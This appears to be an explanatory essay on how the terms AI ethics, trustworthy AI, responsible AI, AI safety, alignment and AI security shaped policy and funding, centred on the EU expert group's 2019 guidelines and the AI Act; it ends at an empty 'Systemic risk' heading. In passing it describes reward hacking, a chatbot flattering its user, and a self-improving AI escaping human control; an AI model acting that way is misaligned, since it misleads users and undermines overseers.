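# How the words safety, alignment, ethics and trustworthiness shaped AI policy and funding

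## Where the competing words came from and how a word can steer policy

Efforts to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) are variously called AI ethics, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, AI safety, alignment and AI security. The meanings of these names overlap, and people often use them as synonyms, but they come from groups with different worries: philosophers of computing, critics of biased software, European officials, company managers, and researchers who feared that a very capable machine would escape human control. Since about 2016, governments, funders and companies have written these names into guidelines, laws, calls for research proposals and the titles of public institutes. The choice of name probably influenced what happened next in some cases, but in others officials had already decided what to do and needed something to call it.

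### The six names

AI ethics is research and policy on the harms AI causes to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions nobody is accountable for. It grew out of computer ethics, a term the philosopher Walter Maner coined in the 1970s for moral problems that computers create or worsen. In *The Responsible AI Ecosystem*, Tollon and Vallor (2025) trace it through the robot ethics and data ethics of the 2000s to what they call the first conference on the ethics of AI, in 2012. That conference was mainly about the future of machines at least as intelligent as people, with little on bias. The present meaning of AI ethics comes more from cases between 2016 and 2018, when reporters and researchers found that systems already in use for criminal sentencing, recruitment and facial recognition treated people unfairly by race or sex. Articles with both "AI" and "ethics"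 in the title rose from 10 in 2015 to 342 in 2020.

Some of this work had quick effects. ImageNet is a large database of labelled photographs that developers use to train image recognition systems. An exhibition by Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen let visitors upload photographs of their faces and see which ImageNet labels they would get. Many of the labels were insulting stereotypes. Five days after the exhibition opened, the ImageNet project announced that it would remove 600,000 photographs of people.

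The EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, use "trustworthy AI" to mean AI that meets a list of requirements, such as fairness, transparency and robustness, so that people can rely on it. An expert group advising the European Commission gave the phrase its official meaning in 2019. Trust itself is different. In *The terminology of AI regulation*, Coleman, Baldridge and Demanuele borrow a definition of trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and vulnerable. This attitude can be mistaken, and it can matter less than officials assume. Ashley Casovan of the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, cites an international survey in which 54% of respondents did not trust AI but 72% accepted its use.

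Responsible AI is a label used mainly by companies, consultancies, armed forces and some funders for internal rules and teams meant to prevent harm from AI products. Tollon and Vallor write that it appeared in 2017 as a reassuring name for research at AI companies and large consulting firms on making products meet social expectations. Google, Microsoft, IBM, Meta, PwC and Accenture have since produced responsible AI principles. European research policy already had a similar phrase, "responsible research and innovation", for considering a technology's social consequences while scientists are still developing it.

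The companies could have said "ethics", which already had a large academic literature. Tollon and Vallor suggest that "responsible" suited them better because it sounds like praise without specifying what it requires, while "ethics" raises questions about justice that a company may not want to ask. Responsibility also looks like something engineers can deliver with checklists and fairness tests, without outside experts on moral or political questions. This explanation is plausible, but it rests mostly on the connotations of the two words, and a company memo comparing them would be much better evidence.

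AI safety can mean preventing any harm from AI, but institutions now commonly use the term in a narrower sense, to mean preventing severe misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. The narrower sense is closer to how the term was first used. At the 2012 conference, "safety" already referred to whether advanced systems would stay predictable. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) begins the history with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on machines that surpass human intelligence. Bostrom argued that research on aligning such a machine has to come first because the result could be very good or catastrophic. Yudkowsky argues that any superintelligence derived from current methods will be uncontrollable and cause human extinction.

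These arguments left a working engineer with little to test. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, turned the concern into five research problems:

- Negative side effects: a system damages something its goal does not mention.
- Reward hacking: a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in the way its designers measure success.
- Scalable oversight: people have to supervise work that they cannot check in full.
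- Safe exploration: a system that learns by trial and error must avoid disastrous trials.
- Distributional shift: conditions in use differ from conditions in training.

Roytburg and Miller tie several of these back to the older worries. Side effects, for example, recall Bostrom's imagined machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. But a person can study side effects in a household robot without holding any view about superintelligence, so many more people could work under the name "AI safety". Governments later broadened the term further. Coleman and colleagues find no consistent definition in research or regulation, and point to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which used the term for harms ranging from intellectual property violations to biological and nuclear threats.

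Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals or values its designers or users intend. Researchers in the safety work just described used the word before it spread to everyday work on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. People who use it disagree on what a system should align with. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) lists the candidates from the literature: standards, wants, motives, intents, goals, values, and preferences of the revealed, stated or idealised kind. These can differ, so a chatbot that flatters its user may satisfy a want but not an idealised preference.

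AI security is protection against attacks on AI systems and hostile uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, weapons development and crime. Roytburg and Miller mention it in a single line, as a related field that adapts safety concerns to present-day systems. The term became prominent as an official title in February 2025, when the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

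### Framing, umbrella terms and empty signifiers

Political and social scientists have several ideas about how names matter. The simplest is framing, which means presenting an issue so that some causes, victims and remedies stand out and others recede. For example, if a program that ranks job applicants marks women down, someone trained in AI safety is likely to say that the designers gave it the wrong objective, and to look for a better one. Someone trained in AI ethics is likely to say that the program has absorbed a history of unequal hiring, and to ask who chose to use it and who can challenge the result. Roytburg and Miller describe the general contrast as control against justice. Both descriptions of the program can be true, but different people receive funding depending on which one is adopted.

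An umbrella term is a broad label under which researchers, funders and officials with different aims can work together and claim money. The idea comes from Rip and Voß's *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology* (2013). One of their examples is "ageing research". Britain's research councils put £486 million into an initiative on ageing whose suggested themes ranged from physical frailty and the ageing brain to quality of life. These themes share few methods but are joined by public worry about "the ageing society". In Rip and Voß's account, scientists are the supply side, offering packages of research with a promise attached, and officials are the demand side, looking for fields whose budgets they can justify. When both sides settle on the same name, work under that name starts to get funded, and institutes, journals and degree courses follow. The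 name is then hard to drop because people's jobs depend on it.

A more abstract idea is the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's "empty signifier", a word left open in meaning so that groups with conflicting demands can unite behind it. Laclau (1996), in *Emancipations*, gives "order" as an example. When a society is falling apart, people want order, and which order they get becomes secondary. Rival parties can then each present their own programme as the way to restore it. Laclau adds that success has a drawback for whoever promoted the word first. If a workers' struggle comes to stand for liberation in general, other groups attach their own demands to it, and its link to the workers' original demands starts to blur.

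Kirk and colleagues see a parallel with "alignment", which has no shared definition and which hardly anyone opposes in principle. They think the word can stay vague only until someone has to measure it. To train a model, a developer must collect judgements from human raters, who need instructions. Some teams simply asked raters which of two answers was better, while a Google team wrote detailed definitions of safety based on the company's AI principles. In both cases, "aligned with human values" has come to mean "rated highly by these people under these instructions", so one can ask who chose the people and wrote the instructions.

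The parallel is looser than the paper's title suggests. Laclau says explicitly that a word with different meanings in different contexts is merely equivocal. To be empty, it must stand for something a whole community feels it lacks, so that rivals compete to supply it. A list of what researchers mean by "alignment" establishes that the word is ambiguous, but establishing that it is empty would take evidence about coalitions.

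### The nanotechnology precedent

Nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, is the best-documented case of a research label that attracted money, and it is old enough for the whole cycle to be studied. Norio Taniguchi coined the word in 1974, and Eric Drexler made it famous in the 1980s with a vision of building things molecule by molecule. In the 1990s, most scientists working at that scale saw no need for the word and called their work materials science or chemistry. Histories of the field now list the 1986 Nobel Prize for the inventors of the scanning tunnelling microscope as a landmark, but Rip and Voß point out that neither the press release nor the inventors' lecture mentioned nanotechnology.

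Meanwhile, some officials and scientists were looking for a better name. *The Ennobling Unity of Science and Technology*, a history of materials research at the US Department of Energy, finds that in the 1990s scientists there treated "nanotechnology" as one of several equally valid labels for recasting their field to suit the politics of the time. Mihail Roco, an adviser at the National Science Foundation, brought federal agencies together around the word from 1997, and in 2000 President Clinton announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative. Scientists then used the word more emphatically in grant proposals, and research centres put it in their names. Publishers had launched 18 "nano" journals by 1998 and 165 by 2010. Other governments compared their spending with America's and argued they must not fall behind.

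In a 2003 news article, *nano a gigantic label*, Drexler complained that the word had "become little more than a marketing term" for work scientists had been doing for decades. Congress had by then earmarked $2.4 billion for the initiative, but little or none of it was going to the kind of project Drexler had in mind. Once the label was valuable, leading scientists had a reason to control who used it, and they dismissed Drexler's molecular manufacturing as science fiction. Grodal (2018), in *Field Expansion and Contraction*, found the same pattern across the field between the early 1980s and 2005. Futurists and government officials first broadened the word's meaning to attract money and prestige, then narrowed it when entrepreneurs, service firms and scientists rushed to claim they belonged to the field.

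Relabelling clearly happened, but how much the word itself changed is less clear. Rip and Voß note that centres were already renaming themselves before the American initiative strengthened the trend, and the journal counts mix new research with old research under a new title. The treatment of Drexler is better evidence that definitions mattered, since being outside the accepted meaning made it harder to claim the money. *Steering with big words* (Bos, Walhout and colleagues, 2014) examines steering by vocabulary more directly, following "sustainability", "responsible innovation" and "valorization" (roughly, putting knowledge to use) through a Dutch nanotechnology programme. The researchers' own priorities worked against the direction policymakers wanted. The words also had different effects once administrators used them to organise the programme, which suggests looking at forms and procedures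 more than at speeches.

### From a word to a decision

A name can affect a decision by at least four routes.

- It can hold a coalition together. "Sustainable development", which a United Nations commission promoted in 1987, gave environmentalists and industry something they could both endorse.
- It can define a legal duty. When a statute attaches obligations to a term, the definition settles who has to comply and with what.
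- It can set eligibility for a grant. Applicants whose work does not fit the title of a programme must reshape the work, redescribe it or go without.
- It can fix an organisation's remit, the set of subjects it is officially charged with, and so give managers a reason to start one project and refuse another.

A coalition benefits from vague words, but someone has to settle what they mean when writing a statute, grant call or remit. That is often when the coalition's members discover that they disagree.

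The use of a word alongside a decision is weak evidence that the word influenced it. Suppose a research council opens a programme called "trustworthy AI" and then funds many projects on explaining how algorithms reach their results. The title may have changed the awards because reviewers turned down good proposals that did not fit it. The council may have already decided to fund that kind of work and chosen the title to describe it. Or officials may have picked the title to please a ministry, and would have funded the same projects under any other.

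These explanations predict different things. If the title changed the awards, the mix of projects should shift only after its adoption, reviewers should cite it when they reject proposals, and a similar programme without it should fund different work. If the title recorded an earlier choice, budgets, hiring plans or drafts from before the naming should already reflect that choice. Another test is to imagine the word gone. The Soft Machines blog post *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology* asks whether nanoscientists would simply go back to being chemists and physicists if "nano" doomed a grant application. If they would, and their experiments stayed the same, the word had changed only how they described their work in applications.

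Private documents can show that officials chose a name to win support, because they record officials comparing names by how an audience will receive them. The history of the Department of Energy is useful because it draws on the minutes of an advisory committee. Public usage is harder to interpret. Casovan has noticed "ethics", "accountability" and "safety" giving way to "action", "innovation" and "impact" in AI governance as the politics changed, but calls this an observation, not data. The shift could mean that people are selling the same work under new names. It could equally mean that their priorities changed and the vocabulary followed. Casovan's own reading is closer to the second.

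Different explanations can hold for the same word at different times. Dutch nanotechnology researchers won public money from 2003 for a programme framed as basic research with some possible applications. In the successor programme, researchers had to present much of their work in terms of energy, water, health and food, and politicians pressed for 15% of the budget to go to research related to the risks of nanotechnology. Scientists had adopted the name "nanotechnology" partly because it attracted funding, and some years later funders could use it to ask for something in return.

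## How the EU expert group settled on "trustworthy AI"

In April 2018 the European Commission, the body that proposes EU laws, published an AI strategy with three aims: more investment, preparation for social and economic change, and a suitable ethical and legal framework. That June it appointed a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and asked the group to write ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment. The guidelines had to be voluntary because Commission expert groups cannot make binding rules. The group published them on 8 April 2019 as the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

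### The group and its rules

Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group for the Commission, describes its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. By 2018 several governments and many private organisations had drawn up ethical principles for AI, and a firm operating across Europe could not easily tell which ones to follow. The Commission wanted a single framework that engineers and managers could apply, so that a developer would know, for example, how to protect "human autonomy". Smuha adds that the group wanted to keep companies from endorsing the principles for publicity and then carrying on as before. This was also the argument for giving companies seats in the group, since they would have to put the guidelines into practice.

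The Commission chose 52 experts from 28 countries. *No red lines*, by the journalists Klöver and Fanta, counts 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, and 26 from industry, half the group, when lobby groups are included. Only four members were experts in ethics. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger of the University of Mainz, complained about that number in slides for the European Parliament in March 2019. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, thought industry had too much weight and pointed out that the group had no academic specialist in data protection. The software company SAP was represented by an employee, a lobby association and the group's chair, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

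Industry held half the seats but could not dictate the text. The rules called for consensus, with a vote only if consensus failed, and any member could refuse to sign and write a dissent instead, though none did. Smuha argues that consensus stopped any one interest from imposing its views on the rest. That seems right about adding text but less so about removing it, since a few determined members could hold up the whole document over a passage they disliked. The group also had only nine months to finish. Smuha mentions that another Commission group, on digital technology and labour markets, had the same nine months but only nine members.

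### From the draft to the seven requirements

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence released its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) for public comment that December, already under the final title. At this stage, trustworthy AI had two components, technical robustness and an "ethical purpose" that combined law, rights and values. The group argued that people would be slower to adopt AI if they did not trust it, and that Europe would then miss much of the economic benefit. It also said ethics could help Europe "develop a unique brand of AI".

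More than 500 comments arrived, and some of them contradicted each other. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank, objected to the draft's negative tone and worried that it would put European students off careers in AI. Others found the tone too optimistic. A more useful complaint was that the draft blurred law and ethics, so that a reader might think voluntary principles could stand in for legal duties. A small legal task force went through the text looking for this problem, and the group split the first component in two. In the final version, AI is trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. The ethical part rests on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, meaning that people can understand how a system works and who answers for it. From these the group derived seven requirements:

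- Human agency and oversight: people can make their own informed decisions and supervise the system.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate and reliable, resists attack and has a fallback plan.
- Privacy and data governance: its operators protect personal data, check data quality and control access.
- Transparency: people can trace and explain its decisions, and know what it can and cannot do.
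- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: its designers avoid unfair bias, make it accessible and involve those it affects.
- Societal and environmental well-being: its developers consider effects on society, democracy and the environment.
- Accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can obtain redress.

The December draft had ten requirements. Most of the reduction came from merging related ones, such as privacy with data governance and non-discrimination with "design for all", while societal and environmental well-being was added as a new heading. Safety was merged with robustness. Safety there means, as it does to engineers, that a system works as it should and fails without doing much damage. The same heading includes security against attack. "Trustworthy AI" therefore covered most of what people elsewhere called AI ethics, along with parts of AI safety and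 AI security.

The last chapter of the Guidelines is an assessment list, which turns each requirement into questions for an organisation to ask about its own system. This was the group's main attempt to go further than earlier lists of principles. Members had hoped to try the questions on a few real cases before publication. *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, by the law firm Freshfields, lists the four cases promised in the draft: medical diagnosis and treatment, self-driving, insurance premiums, and profiling and law enforcement. There was no time for this, so the group proposed a public trial of the list, which ran from June to December 2019. According to Smuha, the Commission has around 700 expert groups and rarely issues a formal policy statement on a group's work. It issued one on the day the Guidelines came out, endorsing the seven requirements.

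### The red lines

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online fashion retailer Zalando, were responsible for drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. They held workshops and, as Klöver and Fanta report, produced a list that included research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI.

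Freshfields' note helps to date the removal of the red lines. A leaked early draft had a section of red lines listing applications that "should not happen on EU-territory". By the public draft of 18 December the section had become "critical concerns raised by AI", and the group admitted that it "did not reach agreement" on how worrying they were. This first change came before the public consultation, so the commenters cannot have caused it. In April the group moved the concerns to a list of examples at the end of the document, and the words "red lines" and "non-negotiable" appeared nowhere in it.

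This change of words also changed the content. Calling a practice a red line means forbidding it, while calling it a "concern" means only that care is needed. Once the group was writing about concerns, it began to add qualifications. In the December draft, it warned of an uncontrollable arms race in autonomous weapons, then added that such weapons could reduce collateral damage. It listed acceptable purposes for identification, such as detecting fraud. For scoring within a limited field, such as schools or driving licences, it asked for full transparency and "ideally" a chance to opt out. The softening was uneven, and the group still wrote that people must always know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine.

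Metzinger and Pachl both blame industry for the deletion. Pachl singles out Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby association whose members included Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta, so the public account of who pressed for the deletion comes from the side that lost. The account is believable because two members with different jobs tell the same story and the companies had an obvious interest. But Bergmann also worked for a company, so industry was not unanimous.

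Metzinger also told the journalists, "There are no more non-negotiable ethical principles in this document," which overstates the change. After the consultation the group added a passage on what to do when principles conflict, and Smuha quotes two sentences from the final text that set limits. Under the first, some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and nobody may weigh them against other goals. Under the second, a system "should not proceed in that form" if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. Metzinger acknowledged in his slides that such situations could arise. But the Guidelines no longer named any application that crossed these limits. A company had to decide for itself whether its product did, and it could usually answer that a different "form" would be acceptable.

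### The long-term risks

The second deletion was a short passage in the December draft about risks from AI much more capable than anything that existed in 2018. It covered three possibilities: machines with conscious experience, machines that make and act on their own moral judgements, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could learn any intellectual task a person can and improve itself without supervision. In a footnote, the group warned that a self-improving AGI might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had carefully built them in. The group considered all three possibilities very unlikely for the time being but potentially very harmful, and suggested spending money to reduce the uncertainty.

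No other subject divided the group as much. Smuha writes that members were still arguing about it in the last hour of their last meeting. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. The final Guidelines kept a brief paragraph recommending regular assessment of longer-term concerns, but only a footnote identified them. It recorded that some members saw superintelligence and similar possibilities as long-term risks while many others thought them unrealistic. The journalists slightly overstate the cut when they write that the section disappeared completely apart from the footnote.

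Metzinger, Dignum and Floridi all work on ethics, and they disagreed about whether the danger was real, so industry does not explain this deletion. Smuha reports that on the most disputed points, including AGI, members often did not divide by background. The deletion left almost nothing about loss of control and catastrophe, the core of AI safety in the narrow sense, in the document that gave "trustworthy AI" its official meaning. The people who objected most strongly to including these topics came from AI ethics.

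### Trustworthy AI as an empty signifier

Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, apply Laclau's idea of the empty signifier to the Guidelines. In their reading, each of the three components stands for a constituency: "lawful" for legal experts, "ethical" for ethicists, and "robust" for the AI industry. Each group could support trustworthy AI while thinking mainly of its own component. Stamboliev and Christiaens think this vagueness, which critics had treated as a defect, made agreement possible. In Laclau's theory, though, the members of such a coalition are never equals, and one of them gets its own interpretation accepted as everybody's. Stamboliev and Christiaens argue that industry did this with trustworthy AI, and they give three reasons.

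One complaint is that the group put ethics second. It wrote of how best "to support AI development" and of giving producers a competitive advantage, and on this view ethics only deals with damage from decisions already taken. The group did have a commercial motive, and stated it more openly in the December draft than in the final text. But the sentence about supporting AI development continues with an aim, that everyone should be able to thrive. In the Guidelines, the group also asked organisations to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they develop a system. A stronger complaint is that the group could recommend this assessment but could not require it.

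Another criticism is that the Guidelines' section on tensions covers only conflicts between ethical principles, such as preventing harm and respecting autonomy. Stamboliev and Christiaens argue that the usual conflict is between ethics and profit. When Amazon's recruitment software turned out to be biased against women, fairness conflicted with the wish to screen CVs cheaply, not with another ethical principle. They also note that the group took a future full of AI for granted, in which governments would have to retrain workers and nobody would ask whether the workers wanted the technology. The text mostly supports this. It does provide that some particular systems should not go ahead, but it does not question the general move towards AI.

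Their best evidence is the assessment list. The "you" in its questions must be a manager or an owner, as in "Did you assess the type and scope of data in your data sets?" Most of the people the group suggests involving work inside the company, in departments such as human resources and quality assurance. One could reply that a checklist for developers naturally addresses developers, and Smuha stresses that the Guidelines also require some riskier systems to be open to audit. Still, the document is voluntary and the company assesses itself, so the company makes the final judgment, whatever the principles in the earlier chapters.

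The claim about the coalition is more convincing than the claim about who won. Between December and April the group went from two components to three, from five principles to four and from ten requirements to seven, but it kept the name "trustworthy AI". One would expect this if the name was meant to keep the members working together. But matching each component to a constituency is artificial. Robustness protects patients and passengers at least as much as it serves companies, and members of the supposed ethical camp disagreed with each other about long-term risks. Stamboliev and Christiaens call their reading partial because it covers one tension in one document, and they do not claim that ethics had no influence.

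Stix (2022), in *Artificial intelligence by any other name*, disagrees that the phrase was empty. In Stix's history, the EU was the first government body to tie its preferred term to clear and verifiable requirements, and the phrase lost its meaning later, when other governments and organisations adopted it without the definition. This is fair to the final document, although "verifiable" is generous for a requirement like societal well-being, which comes with questions but no standard for passing. The two accounts are compatible because the phrase was open to interpretation while the group negotiated and had a fairly definite meaning by the time it finished.

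It is harder to show that choosing "trustworthy" over "ethical" changed any of these decisions. The members who opposed the red lines objected to prohibitions, and would presumably have done so whatever the document was called. The Commission had also set its economic aims before the group first met. But "trustworthy" did link ethics to sales, because customers buy what they trust, and that probably made it easier for 26 industry representatives to sign.

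### Metzinger's charge of ethics washing

Metzinger called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" in an op-ed after the launch, arguing that only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He said that an untrustworthy company or government with good, robust AI would behave badly more effectively. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* excerpts the op-ed.

Some commenters on the draft had made the same objection, and Smuha points to the group's answer, a paragraph in the final text which explains that the term covers the whole setting in which people use a system, including those who develop and deploy it. On that definition, Metzinger's villain with a robust machine does not have trustworthy AI. This deals with the logical problem, but few people who see the phrase on a product will have read the paragraph. Stix finds the same ambiguity in the word. We rely on an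 aeroplane because people we trust have tested it, but we do not normally call the aeroplane itself trustworthy. Calling an AI system trustworthy could encourage users not to ask who tested it.

Metzinger's other charge was ethics washing, which he defined in his slides for the European Parliament as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. A company that prolongs such debates can operate for longer without new laws. The term was already in print when he made the charge. Smuha cites a 2018 book chapter by B. Wagner, *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*.

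There is some evidence that the Guidelines delayed work on legislation. Klöver and Fanta report that the group broke off its discussion of legislation in November 2018 for fear of not finishing the Guidelines in time, and that Digitaleurope saw little need for stricter laws. But the interruption was short. The policy recommendations came out on 26 June 2019, about a month after the date given in the December draft. In them the same 52-member group, including its industry members, asked the Commission to explore binding rules on the "critical concerns" and to consider compulsory traceability, audits and advance checks for AI that could significantly affect people's lives. Smuha also argues that critics were blaming the group for its instructions, since the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines and the text includes an explicit statement that it is not meant to replace regulation. Some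 companies may well have hoped that ethics would be enough, but the EU did go on to legislate, and its AI Act bans several of the practices in the red lines.

Metzinger's overall verdict was kinder than these charges suggest. He called the Guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud", but in the same sentence he called them the best document in the world on the subject, with nothing comparable in the United States or China. The mathematician Olle Häggström worked with him on passages that the group did not adopt. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quotes Metzinger as finding the grounding in European rights "excellent" and the choice of principles "at least acceptable". Metzinger thought the process had destroyed the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies. The case studies, at least, seem to have been dropped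 for lack of time.

As a remedy, he proposed taking the debate away from industry and giving it to the universities. He wanted 12.5% of the planned AI investment to pay for a European ethics hub and a teaching network across the continent's universities. That would have been €2.5 billion if he meant the €20 billion that Klöver and Fanta say the EU had announced.

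## How "trustworthy" and "systemic risk" became legal duties in the EU

The European Commission was not planning a law on AI when it appointed its expert group in 2018. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* gives three reasons why it changed its mind. The expert group had pointed out gaps in existing law, civil society organisations wanted compulsory rules, and some companies wanted legal certainty.

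### From the White Paper to the AI Act

In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a document that sketches a possible law and invites comments. Its title referred to a European approach to "excellence and trust". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) quotes the risks listed in the White Paper's opening paragraph: opaque decisions, discrimination, intrusion into private life and criminal use. Most of these are AI ethics concerns, and none involves losing control of AI.

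The Commission concluded that existing law already covered several of the expert group's seven requirements, and that the main gaps were transparency, traceability and human oversight. It proposed compulsory rules on training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight, mostly for high-risk uses. Makers of other products could apply for a voluntary quality label. The Commission therefore made most of its choices among the seven requirements in 2020, before it published a draft law.

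The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. One of its purposes, under Article 1 of the *Artificial intelligence act* (2024), is to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". But the European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines 68 terms without defining "trustworthy", and no article makes it an offence to sell untrustworthy AI. *Recital 27* lists the seven requirements by name and describes them as "non-binding ethical principles for AI". Courts use recitals, the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, to interpret its articles, but recitals create no duties of their own.

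The AI Act's duties depend on a system's risk category. It bans a few practices outright and imposes detailed requirements on high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or is used in one of eight sensitive areas. The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists these areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. Chatbots and AI-generated media carry lighter disclosure duties, and most other systems carry almost none.

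### What became of the seven requirements

| Requirement in the Guidelines | Duty for high-risk systems | What stayed voluntary or fell to other laws |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Developers must build in ways for people to supervise, override and stop the system | |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | |
| Privacy and data governance | Checks on the quality and origin of data | Privacy falls mainly to data protection law |
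| Transparency | Technical documentation, automatic logs and instructions for use | |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Search for harmful bias in the data and correct it | Inclusive design and diverse development teams are voluntary |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Almost none | Voluntary codes of conduct, for example on energy use |
| Accountability | Quality management, a check before sale, and incident reports | Compensation falls to other laws |

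Most of the requirements that became legal duties are ones a developer can document with a log, a test result or a set of instructions. Societal well-being has no obvious test, and it remained almost entirely voluntary. The Act went beyond paperwork in one respect, by requiring public bodies, and some private ones such as banks that score borrowers, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. The expert group could only recommend such an assessment.

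In *Tracing the Moving Target*, Deoda and Natani tried to measure how far the vocabulary of AI ethics reached binding law. They searched the EU's official database for phrases such as "trustworthy AI", "fair AI" and "safe AI", and collected more than 500 documents dated from January 2018 to 9 April 2025. "Trustworthy AI" appeared in 149, "human-centric AI" in 65 and "ethical AI" in 53. Use of "trustworthy AI" peaked in 2021, the year the Commission proposed the AI Act. Only about 15–20% of the documents containing the phrase were of a type the study classes as binding. Deoda and Natani conclude that the phrase shapes the debate but may not easily turn into regulation.

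The figures are weak support for that conclusion. The binding category includes proposals for directives and resolutions of the European Parliament, neither of which is binding. The EU also produces many reports and opinions for each law, so a low share of binding documents is normal, and one regulation can matter more than many opinions. Deoda and Natani stress that 71% of the "trustworthy AI" documents date from 2020 to 2024, but those five years make up about 69% of the period. More importantly, the count covers phrases, and the Act turned the content of the Guidelines into duties mostly without repeating "trustworthy AI". The search terms also did not include "systemic risk".

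### What became of the red lines

The red lines that the expert group had softened into "concerns" fared better than one might expect, though each had a different fate.

- Scoring of citizens: the Act bans social scoring when it leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment. The ban covers companies as well as the state, although the Commission's proposal covered only public authorities.
- Identification by face: police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Building a face database by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet is also illegal.
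- AI that conceals that it is AI: developers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine unless this is obvious. This is a duty of disclosure, with a lower maximum fine than the bans.
- Autonomous weapons: the Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes.

The Act also bans some practices that were not on the reported list of red lines, such as inferring the emotions of employees or pupils in most circumstances. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The expert group left out the red lines, but legislators restored several of them while still using the word "trustworthy", which weakens the idea that the word had ruled out prohibitions.

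### Acceptable risk and trust

*Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2022) argues that the EU was "overselling its regulatory ambition" in the Commission's proposal. Like the expert group, the EU assumed that people would use AI more if they trusted it, and expected more trustworthy AI to earn that trust. It therefore had to decide what makes a system trustworthy. Its answer was to sort uses by risk, require developers to reduce the risks of high-risk systems, and allow a system onto the market once the remaining risks are acceptable. Laux and colleagues object that acceptable risk and trustworthiness are different things.

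Suppose a welfare office buys software to select claims for fraud checks. The developer tests it, documents the error rate, reduces it and judges the remaining risk acceptable. A claimant whom the office has wrongly accused before may still distrust the software, and with some reason, because the office decides what happens to flagged claims and the claimant cannot switch to another office. *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?*, published in The Regulatory Review, summarises the evidence that Laux and colleagues gathered from 71 academic articles on trust and AI. Trust in public uses of AI depends partly on whether people regard the institution as legitimate and partly on whether they trust the individuals who design and run the system. The causes of trust also vary so much between sectors that one set of rules for all of them is unlikely to produce it.

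People may distrust a well-tested system or trust a bad one. Laux and colleagues also object that the developer makes most of the judgements about risk. They would put laypeople on the boards that assess risk, and they would protect auditors from capture by industry. Their case is strongest for public services, the subject of their review, and weaker for medical devices, where patients may reasonably care most about whether the device works. Their forecast that the Act will do little for trust remains untested because most of the rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

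The best reply to Laux and colleagues can be built from the work of Fraser and Bello y Villarino, who also criticised the proposal but wanted to improve the judgement about acceptable risk. Any law that permits a useful but dangerous technology requires someone to judge how much danger is too much. That judgement can itself be a reason for trust if developers must give principled reasons for it, publicly enough for others to challenge them, and if regulators and affected people have a say. On this view, Laux and colleagues have shown that acceptable risk is not enough for trust, but not that the EU was wrong to regulate it.

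Medical devices show how such a judgement can go wrong. EU law requires device manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", and the Commission took this to rule out considering cost. Manufacturers could no longer tell when to stop reducing risks, and some consultants advised them to keep the economic analysis in a separate document. The Commission's AI proposal used the same phrase, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino warned that it would encourage the same concealment. They preferred the Parliament's version, which required developers to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible" and to involve outside stakeholders where relevant. Any remaining risk would have to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable".

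The final Act includes the words "technically feasible" but not "reasonably judged", and it does not require developers to involve outsiders in the judgement. So the reply works for a law that the EU only partly adopted. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026) points out that the final Act sets no explicit goal for human trust in people or institutions. Officials could therefore defend the Act as a product safety law with an ambitious first article, but they would have to give up some of their promises about trust.

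### Systemic risk

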